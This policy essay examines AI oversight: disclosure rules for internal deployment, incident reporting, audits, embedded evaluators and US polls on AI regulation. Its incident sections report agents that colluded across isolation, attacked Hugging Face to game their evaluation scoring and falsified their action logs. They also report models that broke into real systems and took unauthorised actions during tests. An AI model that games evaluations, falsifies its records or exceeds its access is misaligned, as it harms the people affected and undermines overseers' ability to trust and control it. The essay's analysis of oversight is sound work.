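Disclosure rules are weakest for models that companies use internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU, California and New York rules with a proposed US federal law, and argues that internal use deserves at least as much attention as public release. Companies often give staff "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request, and let internal agents change code or launch training runs. These systems also help determine what the company releases later.

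One problem is deciding when the rules apply. The state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer can use a model internally for months without publishing a transparency report. Developers must still review their safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but no one has defined "extensively". Running thirty thousand research agents surely counts, but it is much less clear whether having twenty researchers try out a model for a month does.

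European law is more favourable to regulators but harder to interpret. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which Kwon and Casper take to include internal deployment. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they doubt that a company speeding up its commercial research could rely on this exemption. The duties for the models inside those systems begin when a company places a model on the market. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be covered.

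On that reading, an internal frontier model would need a full Model Report. Yet Kwon and Casper conclude that the AI Office would mostly receive the company's high-level framework, because the Code ties Model Reports to market release. The two conclusions are hard to reconcile, and the boundaries are untested. Until this is settled, companies have an interest in the narrower reading.

Internal systems also keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February, adding tools and training it on the company's own code. By March the model may be far more capable, but if the company classed each change as minor, it would not have had to report any of them. The European Code has the same weakness, since the developer judges whether a change is "material".

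The state laws partly address this by requiring summaries of internal-use risk every three months, which is a long time at the current pace of development. If the length of tasks that agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by almost 80% between summaries. California lets the developer choose another "reasonable schedule", while New York and Illinois require the regulator to agree to any different schedule.

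A regulator also has to know that a system exists before it can ask about it. Users, journalists and rival companies notice problems with a publicly released model whether or not the developer reports them, but an internal model gets no such scrutiny. New York's register will show which companies are covered but not which systems they run. The problem is clearest in the proposed federal law. Officials could demand a developer's code, data and weights, but the main sanction would be a ban on releasing the model, so a company that kept a model to itself could ignore the law for years.

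Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans before they begin testing. The comparison is fair with respect to visibility, but nuclear and drug regulators have had decades to learn what to look for, and an inspector at an AI company in 2026 would have to learn much of that on the job.

Information that reaches a regulator may go no further. The internal-use summaries are exempt from public records laws in all three states. California's law expressly allows officials to pass incident reports to the Legislature, but neither it nor the Illinois law has such a clause for the summaries. New York's office may share both the reports and the summaries with other parts of government. California legislators could therefore debate the automation of AI research without seeing the only compulsory reports on it,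 which are held by the state's emergency planners.

### When an incident becomes reportable

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

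At least two months passed between the breach and the warning. During that time the government could not check the portal for other intrusions, close the weakness the agent had used, or decide whether to tell patients. Fortunately the effects were small, because nobody in government could have limited them. Governments outside Australia run similar portals, and with an earlier warning they could have used the summer to look for the same weakness.

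It is tempting to conclude that a 72-hour rule would have prevented this, but it probably wouldn't have. The California Legislature defined a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
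- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois use the same list. A breach with minor effects and no injuries would qualify only under the last item, and only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a sufficiently alarming way. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to qualifying because the agents got round OpenAI's restrictions, but lawyers could dispute whether that was deception. The last item also excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour.

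The European Code is broader because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if the company never releases the model. But the company would report the breach to Brussels, and none of the four laws requires a developer to tell the organisation or foreign government whose systems its agents have entered. A duty to notify the victim would have helped Australia more than a shorter deadline for notifying California.

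Deadlines also depend on when the clock starts. In New York, the 72 hours begin once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Since OpenAI did not understand its agents' unauthorised traffic until after its July audit, it could plausibly have argued that the clock started only then. This gives a company with poor monitoring more time to report, which is the wrong incentive.

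The public will see little of the information reported about incidents. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

### How open companies are in practice

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies' openness since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives each of 13 companies one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, such as disclosing how much compute it used to train its flagship model. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

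Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so scores from different years aren't fully comparable. Those changes don't as easily explain the differences between companies, which ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Companies disclosed the least about training data, training compute and what happens after release, including how people use their models.

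The index measures openness about products more than openness about the direction of AI development, and IBM, the top scorer, does not compete to build the most capable models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures on research automation are closer to what a policymaker would want, but the companies can stop publishing them if the numbers become embarrassing.

### What developers could report about internal use

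SB 53 requires a summary of internal risks but doesn't specify what the summary should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) offers a list of contents that companies or regulators could adopt.

| Category | Proposed disclosures |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones; their scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research; the share of internal computing they use; where their abilities go beyond those of public models |
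| Usage | The kinds of task they do; whether they typically run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how |
| Safety measures | The monitoring and other safeguards in place; how the company has tried to defeat them; scores on tests for misalignment and for how easily people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it plans to respond; how it reviews its practices; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are |

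The list applies to any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if the public can use the same model. Kwon and Casper counted only models that a company keeps to itself. The wider definition is better for tracking the direction of AI development, because releasing a research model to customers doesn't change its influence on the company's next model.

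Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. A separate periodic report would work better than a chapter in each release's documentation, because much internal work never leads to a particular product. A company would write a full report after a large jump in its models' abilities, but could mostly reaffirm the last report in a quarter with little change.

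Charnock and colleagues would start with four items that they think bring large benefits with little burden: the worrying behaviours a company monitors and its planned responses, the ways internal abilities differ from public ones, the safeguards in place, and the share of training changes that people review. These are sensible choices for safety, but they leave out a lot that matters for steering. The differences in abilities would show legislators what is probably coming next, and the share of reviewed changes would give some indication of who is in control. But the item on computing, which would best show what a company is betting on, is not among the four.

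### Secrets, security and rivals

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this private. A description of where agents fit into the training process could help a competitor copy it, and details of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. The state laws therefore let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must explain what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years.

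Charnock and colleagues propose tiered disclosure. The public would get a short summary, and regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details through the secure channels that auditors already use in banking. For instance, a company could announce that it monitors all its research agents, show an evaluator how the monitors work, and give a regulator the list of attacks that got through. Some information would need protection only for a while. A company could tell regulators at once which public model an internal one comes from, then publish that a few months later.

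The worry about rivals is more serious, because openness could change the direction of AI development for the worse. If one company revealed that it had moved half its compute to automated research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would send such figures to regulators, or to outside evaluators under confidentiality agreements. That protects against a race, but it also hides one of the most important facts about direction from the public. Publishing the figures late, or as broad ranges, would be a better compromise. Anthropic's prospectus already discloses its split between research and serving users, and competitors can presumably guess much of the rest from hiring and chip orders.

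A company that has to publish its weaknesses may also prefer not to look for them, to protect its reputation. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers could keep their findings confidential, which would make companies more willing to cooperate. Requiring particular tests would be more reliable, because a company could not avoid a bad result by skipping the test.

They also think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a published framework is a written record that others can later use against the company. This seems optimistic. The state laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but they excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith, and the fines are small for companies of this size.

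### Reports that nobody reads

Accurate reports don't help a legislature that can't compare them, and legislatures already can't compare Anthropic's figures on research automation with OpenAI's. Common definitions would help more than longer reports. The Illinois General Assembly took a small step by requiring the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, so a researcher could collect them with a short program. But the figures still can't be compared if companies measure different things. Pistillo and colleagues want a task force at CAISSI, the US government's centre for AI standards, to write a minimum set of measures quickly and improve it over time. Companies could then use the same figures for reports under state and federal laws, which would also answer the complaint that they have to fill in a different form for every government.

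Someone has to make companies use the standard, and New York may be able to do this first. Under the RAISE Act, the new office in the Department of Financial Services can consider further reporting requirements if it finds that they would promote safety and transparency. It could use this power to ask every large developer for the date its staff first used a new model internally, which would take one line on a form.

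## Independent checks on what developers say

A regulator can ask a company when its staff first used a model, but unless someone can check the company's records, the regulator has to trust the answer. Longer reports have the same weakness, because the company decides what goes into them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed a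 figure so close to two from it.

Companies also overlook things, and preparing records for an outsider can bring them to light. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, including one or more that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

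Auditors, embedded evaluators and whistleblowers can all check a company's account, on quite different terms.

| | Periodic audit | Embedded evaluator | Protected whistleblower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Records, systems and staff within an agreed scope | Continuing access, similar to an employee's | Whatever the person sees at work |
| Who pays | Usually the company | The company or donors; in nuclear power and banking, the regulator, largely from industry fees | Nobody, and the person may lose their job |
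| Who may publish | The auditor, often after the company has removed secrets | Depends on the contract or the law | The person can go to the authorities; going to the press is riskier |
| When there is a fault | The auditor reports it and recommends a fix | The evaluator can raise it at once, but only a regulator can order a fix | The authorities may investigate, and the company must not retaliate |

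### Periodic audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent experts to verify developers' safety and security claims and to judge their practices against the law, industry standards and the companies' own policies. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They would see how it trains models, divides its compute and makes decisions. A few auditors might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

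Some audits can establish much more than others, so Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to one system. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and consider risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important.

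An audit can also go out of date within days. If an auditor concluded that a company's agents were safe because they had no internet access, that conclusion would no longer be justified once the company connected them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when those assumptions stop being true.

Auditors usually can't order a company to fix anything. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments also require them from companies that want public contracts. A company with poor audit results could then lose business.

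These audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. A company could do well on all four while building something most people don't want. But auditors who can see how a company divides its compute could also confirm the figures that outsiders need to judge its direction. This would add fairly little to the auditors' work.

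### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator stays at the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk to staff. Such an evaluator might notice that a team had stopped checking its agents' proposals, while an auditor who came once a year might see only a policy that still required the checks.

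Governments already station inspectors at companies in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases resident inspectors at nuclear power stations, and US bank supervisors keep permanent teams at the largest banks. The inspectors work for the regulator, so a company can't choose or dismiss them, even though the industry's fees cover much of the cost. The regulator also has a legal right to enter and can order changes. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

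Having inspectors on site isn't always enough, though. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors were based there. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors found problems but did not make the bank fix them in time. It had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023.

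The nuclear regulator publishes most of its inspection reports, while bank supervisors keep theirs confidential, partly because a bad report could start a run on the bank. AI companies have secrets that could help rivals or attackers, so complete openness is unrealistic. But if evaluators kept their reports confidential as bank supervisors do, the public would learn very little from them about the direction of AI development.

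### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower already works at the company and may have been present when it made a decision. But speaking up can cost them money. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to whoever made the report. Other California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking.

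These rules were not designed for concerns about the direction of AI development. Suppose an engineer learns that their company has begun letting AI agents choose research questions. Unless the company had promised not to do this, the engineer would probably have no breach to report and might struggle to show a specific danger. The financial incentives to report are also weak. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties, but California's SB 53 offers no such reward. Even if it did, 30% of its maximum fine would be $300,000, which is less than many AI researchers have at stake in shares.

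### The Hugging Face investigation

Outsiders have looked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI several times. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they analysed the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

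They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because the evaluation accidentally included impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

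The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. This is a serious problem for anyone auditing AI agents, because the transcripts are the main evidence.

OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice as they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The extra time helped, because on the third visit they learned that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent that was one of the main organisers.

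The investigation still had large gaps. OpenAI limited it to the period from June 26 to July 13 and excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of its own systems, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. The August report is a good account of what the agents did, but a legislator can't learn from it whether OpenAI has dealt with the cause.

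### Two assessments of Anthropic

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they tentatively agreed, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared. They worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they couldn't check the evidence behind it.

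A model that is safe because it lacks ability becomes less safe as it improves, so it matters how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. METR addressed this in November, after an 11-week assessment of whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's evidence was internal test results for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

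METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without that help.

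Readers can't check much of this because of the redactions. Anthropic said it was withholding details that could help its rivals speed up. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions worse, because outsiders can't argue for a different interpretation. A check on how much compute Anthropic gives to safety was also dropped from the assessment, so the public still has only the company's own figure of about 6% of R&D compute, from one week in July.

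It is unclear what should happen after a finding like this. In a companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, and Mowshowitz quotes her view that Anthropic appeared to have already reached the "dramatic acceleration" defined in its own policy. But METR can't make Anthropic accept either reading, and no outside authority has to respond to either one.

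Outside criticism can at least improve a company's reports. In May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could compare them.

### What companies have done since September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, mainly so that others could verify any promise to slow down. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. OpenAI made a matching pledge. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but this commitment is looser because it can be met with a single visit.

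Anthropic has made some progress on independent checks. On September 18 it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, but admitted that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Four weeks later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It also named SecureBio as an evaluator and mentioned early talks with Hugging Face.

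Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that it can still require them to remove some sensitive findings. METR did most of its work for the November assessment before this arrangement and did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. It is too early to know how much more the new team will see.

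OpenAI's known steps are smaller. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, with similar results. These tests are valuable, but the testers left when they finished. Neither OpenAI nor any evaluator seems to have said publicly that a permanent team has started work at OpenAI.

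In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that legislation require both audits and embedded evaluators. Until such legislation takes effect, a company can end the arrangement when it likes.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Accenture has an obvious conflict of interest in evaluating Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying for the evaluation and that Accenture is already Claude Code's largest user. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that own its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that it may well pass that test, but its evaluators would still know that a damning report could hurt a valuable relationship.

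Anthropic agrees that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and says it is paying directly because neither option exists yet. METR refuses payment for its assessments and relies on other funding. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it accepts free computing from the companies it assesses, and used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation.

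An evaluator that refuses payment from companies still depends on them to invite it back. METR was unusually frank about this in its August report. It said it knew its findings might discourage companies from calling in investigators after future incidents, and that this affected some of its judgements in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. This is a good reason not to let companies choose who examines them.

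Assigning evaluators at random would help, and there is good evidence for this from another industry. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally hired its own pollution auditor. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much of this was due to random assignment alone. No frontier AI developer seems to use random assignment, and there are hardly enough qualified evaluators to make it possible.

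Government supervision is the other main remedy, and AI has a partial version of it. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to commission evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute depends mostly on voluntary access, but it has published unwelcome results. In August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which it no longer does, so government evaluators can make serious mistakes too.

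Anthropic's editorial control over outside reviews loosened over the autumn. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the text. In October it could veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it redacted nothing. By November it could only redact private information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. OpenAI had similar redaction rights in August. It let METR publish 30 of the more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the private report, and suggested changes to emphasis and tone.

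Saying that evidence is missing is useful, but it doesn't replace that evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving complete reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. No legislature is publicly known to have obtained the full November report.

The shortage of evaluators may be the hardest problem to fix quickly. METR has worked on almost every deep assessment of the past year, including its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Everyone who relies on METR therefore shares any blind spots it has. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, letting small organisations combine their expertise and creating an "auditor of auditors". Their model is the body Congress set up to supervise accounting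 firms after Enron collapsed. AI has no equivalent in operation yet. The Accenture partnership should add capacity, though consultants will need time to learn what METR's staff already know.

Having more evaluators with deeper access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but a successful attack on a team with employee-like access to Anthropic could expose far more.

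## Finding the values people share

An evaluator with full access to Anthropic could find out how the company divides its compute, but not whether the public would want it divided that way. Someone waiting for a cancer treatment may want AI to progress faster, while a translator who keeps losing work to it may want it to slow down. Steering AI development by shared values makes sense only if people like these can agree on something specific enough to guide a decision.

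### Three kinds of agreement

The policy scholar Barry Bozeman uses the term "public values" for a society's near-consensus beliefs about people's rights, their obligations and the principles behind government policy. In his survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, over 90% supported freedom of speech, freedom of religion, gender equality and physical safety, and over 80% supported privacy and access to health care.

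In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Bozeman's co-author John P. Nelson proposes judging AI by a list of such values: civil liberties, equal rights, democratic governance, the rule of law, national security, public safety, widely shared prosperity, public health and environmental health. A legislator could ask how a new kind of AI system affects each value on the list. This would help people notice effects that benchmarks miss, but they would still have to decide what to do when two values conflict. For example, faster progress in biology could improve public health but endanger public safety, and nearly everyone supports both values. Nelson accepts that people disagree about what these values mean for a new technology, and thinks they find common ground by arguing over actual cases.

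The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a second kind of agreement, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to AI policy. They think it suits urgent problems whose underlying disagreements are unlikely to go away soon. This kind of agreement helped governments agree on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In AI, a hospital afraid of errors, a bank afraid of lawsuits and a researcher afraid of losing control could all support a rule that someone must be able to shut down any AI agent, without settling which danger matters most.

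These agreements can break down when circumstances change. Suppose some people support a pause in AI development because they fear accidents, and others because they fear for their jobs. If developers then solve the safety problem, the first group will want to end the pause and the second won't. Stix and Maas warn about this brittleness, and also that a sloppy agreement can end up as a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", that doesn't commit anyone to anything.

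The philosopher John Rawls set a more demanding standard, an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. A Catholic and a utilitarian might both accept that nobody should lose their livelihood through a decision they can't contest. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which people keep only as long as neither side is strong enough to break it. An overlapping consensus should therefore last longer than an agreement on one measure, but it leaves more to argue about. If a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan, for instance, people could disagree about whether an appeal to another AI system counts as contesting the decision.

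Legislators vote on measures, so in the short term Sunstein's kind of agreement is probably the most useful for steering AI. It is also the easiest kind to look for with an opinion poll.

### What Americans say about pace and regulation

Two large American polls asked about the pace of AI in the last week of September 2026. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers 2,140 adults. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast".

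Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults. When asked which of four options came closest to their view, 30% said AI companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% said companies should slow down. In another question, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

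According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. Both are large majorities, but it is unclear how respondents would rank safety against competition with China. A person can want both, but a government deciding whether to delay a model may have to choose. The 69% is also hard to interpret because in AP-NORC's poll, taken in almost the same week, slightly less than half of adults called competing with China an "extremely" or "very" important priority for the government. Different questions and answer scales probably explain much of the gap.

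### How wording changes the answers

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on what else people can choose. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on 1,007 likely voters, who in June chose between several pairs of policies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about an immediate pause. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a Wall Street Journal poll on a similar question. (The two institutes are advocacy groups that want stricter rules.)

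| What pollsters offered | Share for stopping | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute |
| Stopping, slowing down, or one of two other options | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute |
| A pause in AI development and data-centre construction, to allow for safeguards | 63% | Wall Street Journal, cited by Austin |
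| An immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds | Future of Life Institute |

In one survey, 63% of voters preferred a ban to having no rules, but most preferred safety standards to a ban, which then had only 21% support. A campaigner for a ban could accurately quote the first figure, and an opponent the second. The AI Policy Institute found the same pattern with local data centres. Support for an identically worded ban on them was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards.

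Poll answers also depend on whether and how the question mentions China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Three months later, RMG Research (2026) asked voters whether it was riskier to leave AI companies lightly regulated or to pass strict rules that could let China or a similar country take the lead. Only 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulation, and 23% were unsure. Unlike the Fox News question, this one explicitly presented caution as a risk to the United States' lead.

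People may also answer differently when the question is about a real case. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), American adults recorded spoken answers to open questions. They were mostly sceptical about AI in war, but when they were then asked about the US military's claim that AI had helped it identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, more supported this use than opposed it. The question was not neutral, because it relied on the military's own account of its success.

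Support for binding rules is much more consistent than support for a pause. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and between 59% and 78% of voters supported it each time. The institute used an online panel of volunteers, which is a weaker method than AP-NORC's random sampling, but other pollsters have found similar support. In July, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported that 89% of adults wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one.

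These polls don't measure how much people would give up for safety. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether people would accept a specific sacrifice, such as waiting two more years for a new cancer drug.

### When the majority has no order of priorities

Even perfect questions might not reveal what "the public" wants most. Suppose a government has to choose one main priority for AI and asks 100 people to rank three options: safety, speed (getting better systems sooner) and wide access (making sure everyone can use them).

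| Group | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 34 people who fear accidents but also want new medicines soon | Safety | Speed | Wide access |
| B: 33 people who think faster progress will make AI cheap, and who distrust safety rules | Speed | Wide access | Safety |
| C: 33 people who live where doctors and teachers are scarce | Wide access | Safety | Speed |

Comparing the priorities two at a time gives:

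- Safety beats speed by 67 to 33, because groups A and C prefer it.
- Speed beats wide access by 67 to 33, because groups A and B prefer it.
- Wide access beats safety by 66 to 34, because groups B and C prefer it.

Each person ranks the options consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, a problem the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. Whatever the government chooses, about two-thirds of the people would prefer something else.

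Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the result. If people vote first on safety against speed, safety wins and then loses to wide access. If they start with speed against wide access, speed wins and then loses to safety. If they start with wide access against safety, wide access wins and then loses to speed. A poll that asked only for first choices would put safety ahead by one person, and a newspaper might report that the public wants safety first.

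We can't tell from the September polls whether Americans' priorities for AI form a circle, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, because the pollsters didn't ask for full rankings. There is some evidence that preferences on regulation don't. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 66% to 21%, a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, and standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, which puts standards first, a ban second and no regulation last.

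This is probably because a ban, standards and no regulation lie on a line from strict to lax, and people who want one end usually prefer the middle to the other end. If nobody ranks the middle option last, three options can't form a circle (apart from ties). Safety, speed and wide access don't fit on such a line. Each of the three groups ranks a different priority last, so whichever one goes in the middle, one group likes it least.

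Deliberation can help if people come to see the choice in the same terms. Suppose group C hears that a faulty medical system would do the most harm where there are no doctors to catch its mistakes, and moves safety from second place to first. Safety now beats both alternatives by 67 to 33, and speed still beats wide access, so the circle is gone even though the groups still disagree about plenty. Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that discussion tended to bring people's rankings closer to a common line, mostly on issues they hadn't thought much about. But deliberation can't guarantee this, and an argument that changed a different group's ranking could create a circle.

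Another approach is to ask each group what it could not accept, rather than look for a full ranking. If the government has $100 million to spend on the three priorities, the groups might first agree to spend at least $25 million on each. They can still disagree about the last $25 million, and majority preferences may well form a circle again, but no group can lose everything.

Limits on AI itself work similarly and attract unusually wide support. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The Program for Public Consultation (2026) found that 79% of Americans wanted their government to work for a treaty banning weapons that "can fire on targets without a direct human command". People may be less united once they see a limit's drawbacks, which the off-switch question did not mention.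 Even so, people can probably agree more easily on what nobody should build than on what to build first.

### Asking people how a model should behave

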